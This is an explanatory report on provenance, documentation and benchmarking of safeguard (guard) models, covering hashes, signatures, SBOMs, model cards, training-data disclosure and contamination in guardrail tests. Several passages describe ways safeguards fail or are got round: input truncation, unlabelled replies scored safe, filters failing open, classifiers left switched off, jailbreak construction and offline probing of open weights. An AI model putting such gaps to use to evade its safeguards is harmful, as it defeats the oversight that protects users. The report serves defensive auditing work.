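# Provenance and documentation standards for safety components in AI systems

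## Safeguard models and the records that let others check them

Companies that offer a large language model to the public often add safety components around it instead of relying on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. Safety components are parts of the system meant to detect, block or limit harm, though European law uses the term more narrowly. Examples include a filter that strips out personal data, and the code, policy text and settings around that filter. The most capable kind is the safeguard model, a trained model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers also call it a guard or guardrail model.

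A developer can download a safeguard model for free and run it the same day. Someone else trained it, usually on data the developer has never seen, and tested it in ways the developer may not be able to repeat. Provenance is checkable information about where such an artifact came from, who made it, and what inputs and process they used. Engineers who secure ordinary software have developed several ways to record provenance, some of which work better for AI than others.

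### One prompt, two checks

A user who asks a shopping assistant which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may be asking out of caution or may intend harm.

The application first sends the prompt to the safeguard model. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes the usual arrangement, in which the safeguard labels the prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. For the last two, it may add a category of harm, such as violent crime. If the application blocks the prompt, the main model never receives it. If the prompt passes, the main model writes an answer, which the safeguard also checks. The safeguard can read the whole answer at once, or it can classify the text token by token (a word or piece of a word at a time) as the main model produces it, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

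Ordinary program code can then use the label to show the answer, replace it with a refusal, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two safeguard models that anyone may download, lets developers choose "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions. Large services may run several safeguards in a row. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant text and a slower reasoning model to review it. In some of its launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

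### Four parts that change separately

Whether the cleaning question gets an answer depends on the safeguard's weights, policy text, threshold and surrounding code. Different people may control them, and any one can change without the others changing.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. In a conventional safety classifier, they also contain the policy, in a sense. OpenAI explains that developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns the boundary from these examples without receiving the written rules. Developers have to retrain the classifier to move the boundary. Weights can also change without retraining, because engineers often store them at lower numerical precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the resulting model behaves differently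 but keeps the old name. The difference can matter most for inputs close to the boundary, such as the cleaning question.

Newer safeguards take their policy as input each time they run. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model whose default policy has 8 main dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk. An operator can switch on part of that list, narrow or widen its rules, or write new ones for a particular product. The same weights can therefore allow a question in one application and block it in another. The wording around the policy also matters. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of how safeguards cope with retrieved documents in their input, prints its prompt template. The template places the unsafe categories between two marker lines, adds the conversation, and asks for a verdict on the last message only, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any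 violated categories on the second. Two of the safeguards in the study, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, also need special start and end markers. A developer who edits the categories, or asks about the whole conversation instead of the last message, is running a different safeguard even though the weights are the same.

Thresholds are the simplest of the four to change. The content filter in Microsoft's cloud service rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity for four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft says that by default the filter blocks medium- and high-severity content and allows low-severity content, in both prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers can set the thresholds separately for prompts and answers, and those with Microsoft's approval can turn the filter off.

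The code around a safeguard model gets the least attention, and it can override everything else. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares its own system with a safeguard called X-Guard. The program that ran X-Guard translated each input into English, cutting it off at 512 tokens, and then searched X-Guard's reply for a label. When the reply was a long, essay-like analysis without any category code, the program recorded "safe". That may be a reasonable choice for scoring a research comparison. In a product, the same rule would let through any prompt that produced such a reply, and harmful text after the cut-off would never reach the safeguard.

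### Failures that raise no error

Most software components fail visibly. A program that loads the wrong version of a library tends to crash or print an error that points to the cause. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that AI systems keep running and returning plausible results, so a fault shows up only in statistics gathered over time. One of their examples is a guardrail update that starts to block valid answers. Some users will complain about that, but a safeguard that misses harm is harder to notice. It labels the harmful content "safe", the same label it gives harmless content, and a user who wanted the harmful answer has no reason to report it.

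A safeguard can even stop working entirely without interrupting the service. According to an older edition of Microsoft's documentation, if the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. A blocked prompt returns HTTP status code 400 (bad request), but an unfiltered answer returns code 200 (success), with an error message in one field of the response recording that no filtering took place. Developers will miss the lapse unless their code checks for that message, because the answer otherwise looks normal.

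Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used one of its models to screen every message those people had sent, which produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

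The damage was therefore probably small. But the fault lay in a setting, and nothing in the account suggests that the classifiers themselves were faulty, so an inspector who examined only their weights and test scores would have found no problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment, published while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms. The company that built and ran the safeguard overlooked the gap for eleven months, so an outside customer would have little chance of noticing a similar one. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that systems tag every response with the identifiers of the model, prompt template and guardrail configuration that produced it. They report that mainstream serving software does not yet do this.

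### Five questions for an outsider

People may never notice during use that a safeguard is weak or missing, so anyone who depends on one needs records to check beforehand. Those records must contain the answers to five questions.

1. Who published it? A familiar name on a download page may belong to someone else.
2. What is it made of? The answer covers the base model, the training data and the software packages that the safeguard needs in order to run.
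3. How was it made? A list of ingredients leaves open what the makers did with them, and whether anyone interfered.
4. How well does it work, and on what evidence? A score means little without the test, the policy and the threshold behind it.
5. Is the documented version the one running? This applies to the policy, threshold and code as much as to the weights.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a reputable company can publish a weak safeguard, and an operator can leave an excellent one switched off.

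### Records borrowed from ordinary software

The main tools for answering such questions come from software supply-chain security, which tries to protect programs from tampering before they reach users. Most of the tools existed before 2020, but one attack brought them to governments' attention. In December 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and added a backdoor to its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed them. In May 2021, President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity that told the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, which the department published that July.

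A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. A hash list for a small safeguard model might look like this, with invented values and most of the digits left out:

```
config.json          7d1f0a...c93e
model.safetensors    e42b96...08d5
tokenizer.json       19c7e8...ab60
```

The first file contains the model's technical settings, the second its weights, and the third the rules for splitting text into tokens. If someone alters a single weight, the second hash no longer matches, but the other two still do. A hash can therefore help someone with access to the files on the running machine check whether it is using the documented version. It doesn't show how the file was made. The list also omits the policy text, the threshold and the surrounding code, though a publisher could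 add them because they are files too.

An attacker who replaces a model can also replace its hash list. A digital signature makes that replacement detectable. The publisher signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If the list changes afterwards, verification fails. A signature is evidence of who published the safeguard only if the reader knows whose key it is, because a stranger can sign a harmful model with their own key and the signature will still verify. Even a signature from the real publisher doesn't show that the contents are safe, since the compromised SolarWinds updates carried a valid signature from the company.

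An attestation is a signed statement that ties a claim to a file's hash. A build service might attest that it produced the file with hash e42b96...08d5 from a particular version of the source code on a particular day. The in-toto framework produces a signed record for each step of a build, and the SLSA standard grades how trustworthy such records are. Attestations mainly document how a safeguard was made, but a testing laboratory could also attest to a test score, which would be evidence of how well the safeguard works. In either case, the reader has to trust the signer. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that attestation only relocates the problem, because an intruder who controls the training machines can obtain a valid attestation for a poisoned model.

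A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a product's components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies, replaces the 2021 list. Each entry gives a component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, along with the other components it depends on. If an entry is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. When Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects, those projects drew in 11,508 packages, and nearly four lines of code came in indirectly for every line in the 48 projects. An SBOM can describe a safeguard's software components, but CISA's list adds no fields for other aspects of AI systems, such as training data. It also lets authors leave out files that are not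 code, so a safeguard's threshold may not appear. The author's signature protects the SBOM from later changes, but CISA does not cover whether the contents were accurate to begin with.

A reproducible build gives the same file, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same inputs, so an independent party can rebuild the program and compare hashes instead of trusting the builder. This is the strongest available evidence of how a piece of software was made, and it could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which attackers inserted during the build. The method suits the code around a safeguard and fixed steps such as converting a model between file formats, but not training, because two runs of the same training procedure normally give different weights.

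Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that accompanies a machine learning model and describes its intended use, performance and limits. A safeguard's card is the natural place to look for how well it works, and a thorough card also covers what went into the model and how its makers trained it. Cards can also include practical details, such as the special markers that Llama Guard needs, which are listed in its model cards. All of this is the publisher's own account, in prose that a computer cannot easily check. Unless the card gives the hash of the file the publisher tested and the policy and threshold used, a reader cannot tell which safeguard the scores apply to.

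## What publishers of open safeguard models disclose

Seven well-known families of open safeguard models are Llama Guard (Meta), ShieldGemma (Google), Granite Guardian (IBM), Qwen3Guard (Alibaba), Nemotron Content Safety (NVIDIA), WildGuard (the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, an American non-profit) and gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI). All seven publishers let outsiders download the weights. They differ much more in what they disclose about the training data, which largely determines what a safeguard treats as harmful.

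### The published record

Most publishers spread the information over several documents. Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* is short, but *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the data at length. IBM explains Granite Guardian's data on a documentation page and names the base model in cards such as *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*. The newest of the seven releases, from June 2026, has a long card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). The main document for gpt-oss-safeguard is OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Meta's card for the first Llama Guard dates from 2023 but still matters because Meta reused that model's English data in a later version, according to *Llama Guard 3 8B*. The table compares these five families.

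| | Llama Guard (first version) | Granite Guardian | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Meta's card | IBM's documentation and card | NVIDIA's card and announcement | Ai2's card, paper by Rao and colleagues | OpenAI's report |
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Granite 3.1 8B Instruct (for version 3.1) | Google's Gemma-3-4B-it | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b |
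| Source of safety data | Prompts from Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset, new answers from Meta's models, in-house attack examples | hh-rlhf samples, answers from Granite and Mixtral models, synthetic additions | Internal and public NVIDIA data, Wikimedia images, synthetic text | Synthetic prompts and answers, real user prompts, older safety datasets | Not stated |
| Size | About 13,000 examples | Not stated | Under a million images and under a billion tokens | 86,759 items | Not stated |
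| Labels | Meta, in house | People at the firm DataForce; not stated for synthetic data | People, plus Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models | GPT-4, OpenAI's Moderation API, older human labels | Not stated |
| Data available to download | No | Not stated | Yes, perhaps not all | Yes | Not stated |
| Test sets named | Meta's own, OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat | LLM-AggreFact, GuardBench | 14 outside benchmarks | WildGuardTest and ten public benchmarks | OpenAI's own, OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat |
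| Licence | Llama 2 licence | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 and Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Signed files | Not stated | Stated for general Granite models, not for Guardian | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Publishers disclose the base model and the licence most fully, which a developer needs to know to run a safeguard lawfully. Even a long report can leave out a lot about training data. OpenAI says it collected examples of conflicting instructions and added no biological or cybersecurity data, but it doesn't describe the examples that taught its safeguard models to apply a policy. OpenAI's report contains ten tables of results, but only two measure how well the models classify content. The others test them as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against.

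NVIDIA gives far more detail, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. However, it gives only upper limits for the size of that data, such as "less than a million images", so the actual size could be much smaller. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a newer open safeguard, accounts for every row of one of its datasets. Of 1,910,372 rows, its developers dropped 830,180 without an answer, set aside 25,000 for validation and development, and trained on the remaining 1,055,192. They also checked that none of the 29,325 examples in the matching test set appeared in the training data.

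The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba trained the model on more than 1.19 million samples and explains how the company generated and labelled them. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written safety guideline as input along with each text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that Google advertises the model for four categories of policy, so a developer who writes a broader guideline is using it beyond what Google advertises.

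These documents rarely mention signatures. IBM is the exception. Its *Granite trust, safety and security* gives commands for verifying its language models, but warns that model signing is still experimental. The file list for *granite-4.1-8b*, a general-purpose IBM model, includes a signature file. IBM's instructions say the method also covers two other Granite products, but don't mention Guardian, its safeguard model. A customer can therefore confirm that the general-purpose model came from IBM without knowing whether the same check works for Guardian.

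### WildGuard: data that an auditor can read

In 2024 Rao and colleagues compared eleven moderation tools, including their own. Nine had downloadable weights, but only three of those came with their training data. WildGuard, published by Ai2, was one of the three.

The training set combines five kinds of material, and the counts in the paper add up exactly to the stated total:

| Part of the training set | Items |
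|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with answers | 35,642 |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 |
| Examples of hard-to-classify answers, with some prompts alone | 3,501 |
| Prompts from real users | 1,888 |
| Prompts from older, human-written safety datasets | 9,491 |
| Total | 86,759 |

Rao and colleagues first generated harmful prompts in 13 categories, along with harmless prompts that look alarming or touch on sensitive subjects. They rewrote many of both kinds as jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Each jailbreak combined two to seven tricks taken from real conversations. They then sent prompts to a range of language models, once with an instruction to refuse and once with an instruction to comply, so that the safeguard's data would include both kinds of answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 labelled the results, and the team recategorised answers that did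 not match their intended label.

To test these labels, the team had human annotators label 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority human vote on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, 95% for whether the answer was a refusal and 82% for whether the answer was harmful. Some of the disagreements about harmful answers were probably over hard cases, because people also disagreed with each other when they labelled the separate test set. Their agreement on harmful answers there was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

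Anyone who doubts the 82% figure can draw a different sample from the published data and relabel it. An auditor can also check how the dataset treats a particular subject, such as questions about mixing cleaning products, and search it for benchmark prompts. When a dataset is closed, outsiders have to trust the publisher on all of these points.

Even an auditor who reads all 86,759 published items has no direct proof that Ai2 trained the downloadable weights on exactly those items. The card names the dataset but gives no hash for it. The paper and the card also report slightly different results. The paper reports an improvement of up to 26.4% in detecting refusals and up to 3.9% over GPT-4 on harmful prompts, while the card gives 25.3% and 4.8%. The card may date from an earlier draft of the paper, but without a hash beside each set of results, a reader can't rule out that they describe two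 different versions of the model.

### Llama Guard: an account without the data

Meta gives a clear but incomplete description of its first safeguard model. Meta's researchers took prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of conversations, and discarded the original answers. They used jailbreaks to get new, rule-breaking answers from Meta's own models. Then they added their own attack examples and labelled everything in house, using six categories of harm.

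An auditor of Llama Guard can download hh-rlhf, the dataset from which Meta took its starting prompts. The model card defines the six categories, so the auditor can also write test questions for each and check whether the model follows the definitions. For example, it should flag instructions for making a chemical weapon under "Guns & Illegal Weapons". But the auditor can't see which prompts Meta selected, what its models answered, or how the annotators applied the definitions to difficult cases. If Llama Guard misclassifies a prompt, the auditor can't tell from the card whether the cause is a wrong label, a lack of similar examples or something in the base model.

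Outsiders can't repeat all of the tests Meta reports for Llama Guard. On Meta's own test set, which is not public, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On the public OpenAI Moderation set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. Meta cautions that the comparisons are inexact because the tools define harm differently. A model trained on Meta's categories would also be likely to do well on a test built around them.

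For Llama Guard 3, Meta collected further human and synthetic data to cover more languages and the use of software tools. Llama Guard 4, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists as its latest safeguard, has a different base model. According to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), Meta made it by pruning Llama 4 Scout, a larger general-purpose model, which means removing parts of the network to make it smaller. An auditor of the current version therefore has to consider Llama 4 Scout's training as well as the safeguard's own later training.

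### Inherited labels and base models

Even a publisher that releases all its safety data depends on decisions made at other companies. WildGuard was trained largely on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 tended to label questions about cleaning products as harmful, WildGuard would probably do the same, although nobody at Ai2 had chosen this. Readers could see the labels in WildGuard's training data but not the reasons for them, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights or training data. The labels for prompts from real users came from OpenAI's Moderation API, and Rao and colleagues did not include these in their human audit.

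Alibaba relied mostly on its own models to build Qwen3Guard. It used several Qwen models to produce preliminary labels, and reports that the combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled set (F1 balances missed harm against false alarms). It used Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which had no safety training, to write the unsafe answers because models with such training rarely produce them.

NVIDIA also used Qwen models to build its safeguards. People annotated much of the data for Nemotron 3.5, but NVIDIA filled gaps with synthetic examples. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Pixtral judged some of these examples. Two more Qwen models wrote the reasoning that NVIDIA used to teach the safeguard how to apply custom policies. NVIDIA trained an earlier safeguard on explanations by Qwen3-32B, according to *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026).

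These connections matter to an operator who runs two safeguards hoping one will catch what the other misses. Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 come from different companies in different countries, but a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, possibly the same one, helped label the data for each. Prompts from hh-rlhf went into Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard. This overlap doesn't prove that the safeguards make the same mistakes, but operators should test for shared mistakes, and they can only know to do so if publishers name their sources. NVIDIA's card is unusually good in naming them.

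Publishers usually build a safeguard on a base model that has already learned from far more text than the safety data contains. Mistral AI has not released the training data for Mistral-7B-v0.3, WildGuard's base model, so only what Ai2 added is open. Searching WildGuard's own training set would not show whether the base model was trained on a benchmark's prompts or contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. IBM is in a better position because it made both Granite Guardian and its base model. It reports that it discloses the sources of Granite's training data, though this is less than releasing the data itself.

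Outsiders can at least check which base model a publisher used, if its weights are public. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W the result is

W′ = W + sBA,

where B and A are narrow matrices and s is a fixed number. NVIDIA gives their inner dimension as 16, so the correction BA can have a rank of at most 16, far below that of a typical large weight matrix. An auditor can download both models, subtract Google's weights from NVIDIA's and examine the difference. If the card is accurate, around 16 directions should account for nearly all of the difference in each matrix that NVIDIA adapted, apart from rounding. That would be good evidence for the base model and the training method. It would reveal almost nothing about which examples NVIDIA used, or what went into Gemma.

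### One upload, two accounts of its author

Sometimes it is unclear who made a safeguard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safeguards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One model came from an account called llamas-community. Young lists its organisation as "Community" and describes the model as a community fine-tune, meaning that someone outside Meta had trained Llama Guard further.

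The model card and file history of llamas-community's *LlamaGuard-7b* suggest that it is an unofficial copy of Meta's model. The card is written from Meta's point of view, with references to "our in-house LLaMA models", and mentions no training by anyone else. It still contains the placeholder "[LINK TO PAPER]", as if someone had copied it from a draft. The file history shows a single upload by a user named "guarding-llamas", with Meta-style licence and usage-policy files alongside the weights. Young was probably right that the model was not an official release, but probably wrong that it was a fine-tune.

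That is still an inference, because someone who had altered the weights could have uploaded the same card, and the page has no signature to rule this out. It also has no plain statement such as "unmodified copy of Meta's release", which would at least commit the uploader to a claim. The sample code downloads the model from Meta's official account rather than from this copy, so a developer who ran it to test the copy would have tested the wrong files.

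Publishers disagree about the origin of the llamas-community upload. TheBloke, in *LlamaGuard 7B*, published compressed versions of the model and linked to the upload as Meta's "original" model. Featherless, a hosting company, credits llamas-community as the developer in *LlamaGuard 7b* (2023). Depending on the page, a developer could conclude that the upload is Meta's original, a modified version of it or someone else's model. Young's test scores are evidence about Meta's first Llama Guard if they come from an unmodified copy, but not if somebody retrained it.

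Hashes could resolve the question without relying on the uploader's word. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for large files, including a 13.5 GB weight file in Kim's *LlamaGuard-7b-4.65bpw-exl2*, another derived version. The llamas-community upload contains a file with the same name and size. Anyone with access to Meta's official files can compare the hashes, but that upload stores the weights twice, once in a single file in Meta's format and once in three files for Hugging Face's software. A match on the single file would not show whether someone had changed the other three, which most developers would load.

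If every weight file's hash matched, the upload would be a copy. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because converting a model to another format also changes its hash. The auditor would have to load both models and compare their weights directly.

Meta could make copies of Llama Guard 3 easier to verify by publishing a signed list of hashes. The official repository once included a checksum file listing hashes, but the change history in Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B* records its deletion. Developers may not have missed the file, since Hugging Face calculates its own hashes. But it hashes whatever an account uploads, including a stranger's altered copy of Meta's model.

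### Reasons to withhold safety data

Training a safeguard takes examples of what it should block, so the training set is partly a collection of harmful material. NVIDIA trained an internal model to write unsafe answers, and told its annotators to skip very graphic images for their own protection. Publishing the whole collection would expose other people to some of that harm. Publishing real conversations also raises a privacy problem, because people type names, health problems and other private details into chatbots without expecting strangers to read them.

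Copyright can also keep publishers from releasing their data. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), which announces its latest safeguard, NVIDIA says that most open safety models come without their training or evaluation sets, and that the problem is worse for images and video because they often have restrictive licences. NVIDIA nevertheless released a dataset with the model, including the written reasoning it had used in training. The release may be incomplete, since the model card lists internal NVIDIA data among its sources.

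Publishing a safeguard's training data could also help attackers work out which jailbreaks it may not have seen. WildGuard's training set, for example, includes more than 15,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, which an attacker could study for gaps. Withholding the data for an open model slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can try any number of prompts on their own computer, without the publisher noticing, until one gets through. The case for secrecy is stronger when a company runs the safeguard on its own servers and can detect or block people who probe it.

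Objections about privacy and copyright usually apply to only some of the data. A publisher that can't release 5,000 photographs could still release the text, along with a count of what it left out and why. It could also publish the rate at which human reviewers agreed with the labels, as Rao and colleagues did, without exposing any harmful examples. An outsider who suspected the publisher of choosing convenient figures would still need some form of access to the data, or at least a way to hold the publisher to that data later.

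### Gates, hashes and outside assessors

A gated release makes people identify themselves before they can download a model or dataset. Ai2 asks anyone who wants WildGuard for their name, organisation, location and intended use, then grants access automatically. This gives Ai2 a record of who has the model but doesn't keep anyone out. Ai2 also asks users to agree to research use, but the Apache licence on the same page permits commercial use, so a company may not know which terms apply. For sensitive training data, a publisher could review each request by hand, but it would then have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher.

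Gating also works only if nobody redistributes the files. Meta gates Llama Guard too, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard*. Yet an account called "project-free-llama" has a page that carries Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* and offers the model under the account's own name. Developers who don't want to fill in an access form have a reason to use such copies, but they then face the same doubts about origin as users of the llamas-community upload.

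Publishing hashes of the training data reveals much less than a gated release. Suppose Meta had published the hash of its file of 13,000 examples in 2023. Nobody could have read the examples from the hash, but Meta could not have replaced the file later without risking detection. If a court or an auditor obtained the data, they could confirm that it was the file Meta had hashed. The hash alone would not show that Meta had used the file to train the model.

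A publisher could go further and hash every prompt separately. Outsiders could then hash the prompts in a benchmark and look for matches to see whether the safeguard had been trained on any of them. The method only finds exact copies, so a single extra comma would hide a match. It also leaks information, since anyone who guesses a prompt correctly can confirm that it is in the set. This is a drawback for personal data, because someone who knows roughly what a person typed could test different versions until one matched.

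Outside assessors can avoid both problems by reading the data without publishing it, and two of the largest AI companies have recently given assessors some access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The company can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

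If such an agreement covered a safeguard's training data, an assessor could do most of what the public can do with WildGuard. They could relabel a random sample, search for benchmark prompts and trace which labels came from other companies' models. The public would learn the results but not see the examples, so the terms of publication would matter a great deal. A company might reasonably remove a private conversation from the report, but if it also removed the proportion of wrong labels as confidential, readers would again have to rely on the company's own card.

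For an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the assessor would also have to publish the hashes of the weights they examined, because anyone may fine-tune the model and share the result under a similar name.

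## Safeguard models that score lower on unfamiliar prompts

The test score on a model card measures how a safeguard handled one set of prompts, but customers need to know how it will handle the prompts their own users send. Its performance on the two can differ a lot, especially if the test prompts were also in the training data, a problem called contamination. The safeguard can then score well by recognising prompts from its training data.

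Young tried to measure the difference in November 2025 by giving ten safeguards two kinds of prompts. About 1,300 came from public sources: the JailbreakBench benchmark, two collections of jailbreaks called TrustAIRLab and jackhhao, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. The other 145 were new, and most of these were requests for harmful help with a plausible professional or academic reason.

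All nine safeguards in the published comparison scored lower on the new prompts. The comparison leaves out the llamas-community upload. The last column below gives an estimate, based on Young's totals, of how far each score would have fallen just because the new set had a larger share of harmful prompts.

| Safeguard | Public prompts (% correct) | New prompts (% correct) | Gap (points) | Part due to the mix (points) |
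|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 24 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 20 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 16 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 14 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 3 |

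### How much the mix explains

Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, or 93%. In the public set the share was about 62%. This matters for a safeguard that lets nearly everything through, because it gets the harmless prompts right and most of the harmful ones wrong. If harmful prompts were equally hard in both sets, the change in the mix alone would lower a safeguard's accuracy by

(0.93 − 0.62) × (accuracy on harmless prompts − accuracy on harmful prompts).

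LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones, so the formula accounts for about 24 points, nearly all of the model's gap. Qwen3Guard-8B was almost as accurate on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so the formula accounts for only 3 points of its 57-point gap. It caught about 90% of the harmful prompts that were public but at most 36% of those that were new.

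These estimates rely on totals that don't add up. Young reports 1,445 prompts in the whole test, but the counts for the five sources sum to 1,545. The error is in the harmless prompts, which sum to 610 instead of the stated 510. Perhaps Young left out JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts or used fewer ordinary conversations than planned. With 100 more harmless prompts in the public set, the estimate for Qwen3Guard-8B would still round to 3 points.

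Young identifies Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the safeguard that generalized best to new prompts. The 6.5-point gap between its scores on familiar and new prompts is within the ±8.2-point margin of error for the new set. It also caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. A small gap is a poor reason to choose a safeguard unless its scores are also good, because random guessing would show no gap on average.

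### Contamination or difficulty

Contamination is a plausible explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop in score, because some developers train safeguards on the collections in the public set. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists jackhhao among that detector's training data. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, trained one version of their detector on TrustAIRLab's prompts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, used JailbreakBench to build some of the training tasks for a safeguard called Tri-Guard. Young tested none of these three safeguards, but their developers used public data, and other developers could easily have done the same.

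The new prompts may also be harder. Many of the public ones ask for something harmful outright, while a request that comes with a respectable reason takes more judgement. Sometimes the right answer is debatable. One new prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, like the cleaning question in the first section. It belongs to a group of ten borderline prompts, and Young counted about 88% of the verdicts on that group as harmful prompts let through, so the study must have expected a refusal for nearly all ten. A safeguard that allowed the question may have been applying its own policy correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they weren't applying Alibaba's or IBM's policy.

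Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the new prompts were not harder for every safeguard. Qwen3Guard may have had an unfair advantage on the public prompts, but it is equally possible that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was so unreliable that difficulty made little difference to it. Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination.

With a list of Qwen3Guard's training data, an auditor could test for contamination directly. They could divide the JailbreakBench prompts into those the model had seen in training and those it hadn't, then compare its accuracy on each group. Both groups come from the same benchmark, so they should be about equally difficult. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of each, contamination would explain very little of the fall in accuracy on new prompts. If it caught nearly all of the prompts it had seen and a third of the others,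 contamination would probably explain most of the fall. Writing more new prompts can't replace this comparison, even if they match the old ones in difficulty, because an outsider still wouldn't know which of the old ones the model had seen. Statistical tests for memorisation can raise suspicion, but they rely on inference from a model's behaviour rather than a record of its training data.

WildGuard is the obvious model to check first, since its safety training data is public and its score fell by 45.6 points. Young doesn't report searching that data. A search would take little effort, though it wouldn't cover the data used earlier to train WildGuard's base model.

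### A perfect score and a zero

Neves and colleagues reported an even larger fall in June 2026. They tested Protect AI's detector on two sets of prompts and measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The detector scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written, some of which overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, it scored 0.000. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence that the detector had memorised public examples.

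A simpler explanation is that the test used the detector for a job it wasn't built to do. Protect AI built it to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a model, and warns on the card that it doesn't detect jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for harmful content. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that the same detector caught every attempt to extract a secret password but none of the plain harmful requests. A detector built only for prompt injections would show that pattern even if it had memorised nothing.

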